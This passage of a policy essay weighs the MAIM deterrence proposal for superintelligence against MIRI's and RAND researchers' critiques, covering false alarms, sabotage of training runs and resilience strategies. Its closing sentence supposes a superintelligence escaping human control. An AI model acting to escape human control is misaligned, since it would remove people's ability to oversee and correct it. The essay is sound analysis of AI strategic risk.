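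A state may want heavy defences simply to keep its models from being stolen, as Aschenbrenner and also Harris and Harris recommend. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, would treat a rival's heavy defences, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as confirmation of hostile intentions. Under MAIM, sensible protection against theft could therefore look like preparation for a bid to dominate the world.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It also argues that sabotage would probably only cause delay. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, add that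 a state loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well continue and risk an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence would tempt states into sabotage whether or not anyone had planned for it. They argue that an agreed series of escalating responses would at least let a state show its alarm before it used missiles. They think an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think some vagueness about the trigger is useful, and note that the United States deters attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response.

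Their reply is convincing about the danger of an unplanned race, but less so about false alarms. An intelligence recursion would happen inside a building that may look like any other data centre, whereas a cyberattack on a power grid has visible victims. With the error rates in the earlier example, if a state sabotaged every project its first test flagged, more than half of its targets would be innocent. The early stages of MIRI's draft handle this risk better, because the accused can answer and inspectors can look before anyone does damage. Once a country claims an emergency, though, the draft offers little more protection than MAIM.

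MIRI suggests making deterrence more reliable by setting the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to detect than automated research, but limiting them would also stop many harmless uses of AI.

Some RAND researchers would rely less on attack. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to be better able to withstand a rival's progress and attacks in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A country that could survive a rival developing superintelligence first would have less reason to strike on doubtful evidence. But resilience might not be enough if superintelligence gave its first owner total control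 or escaped human control.
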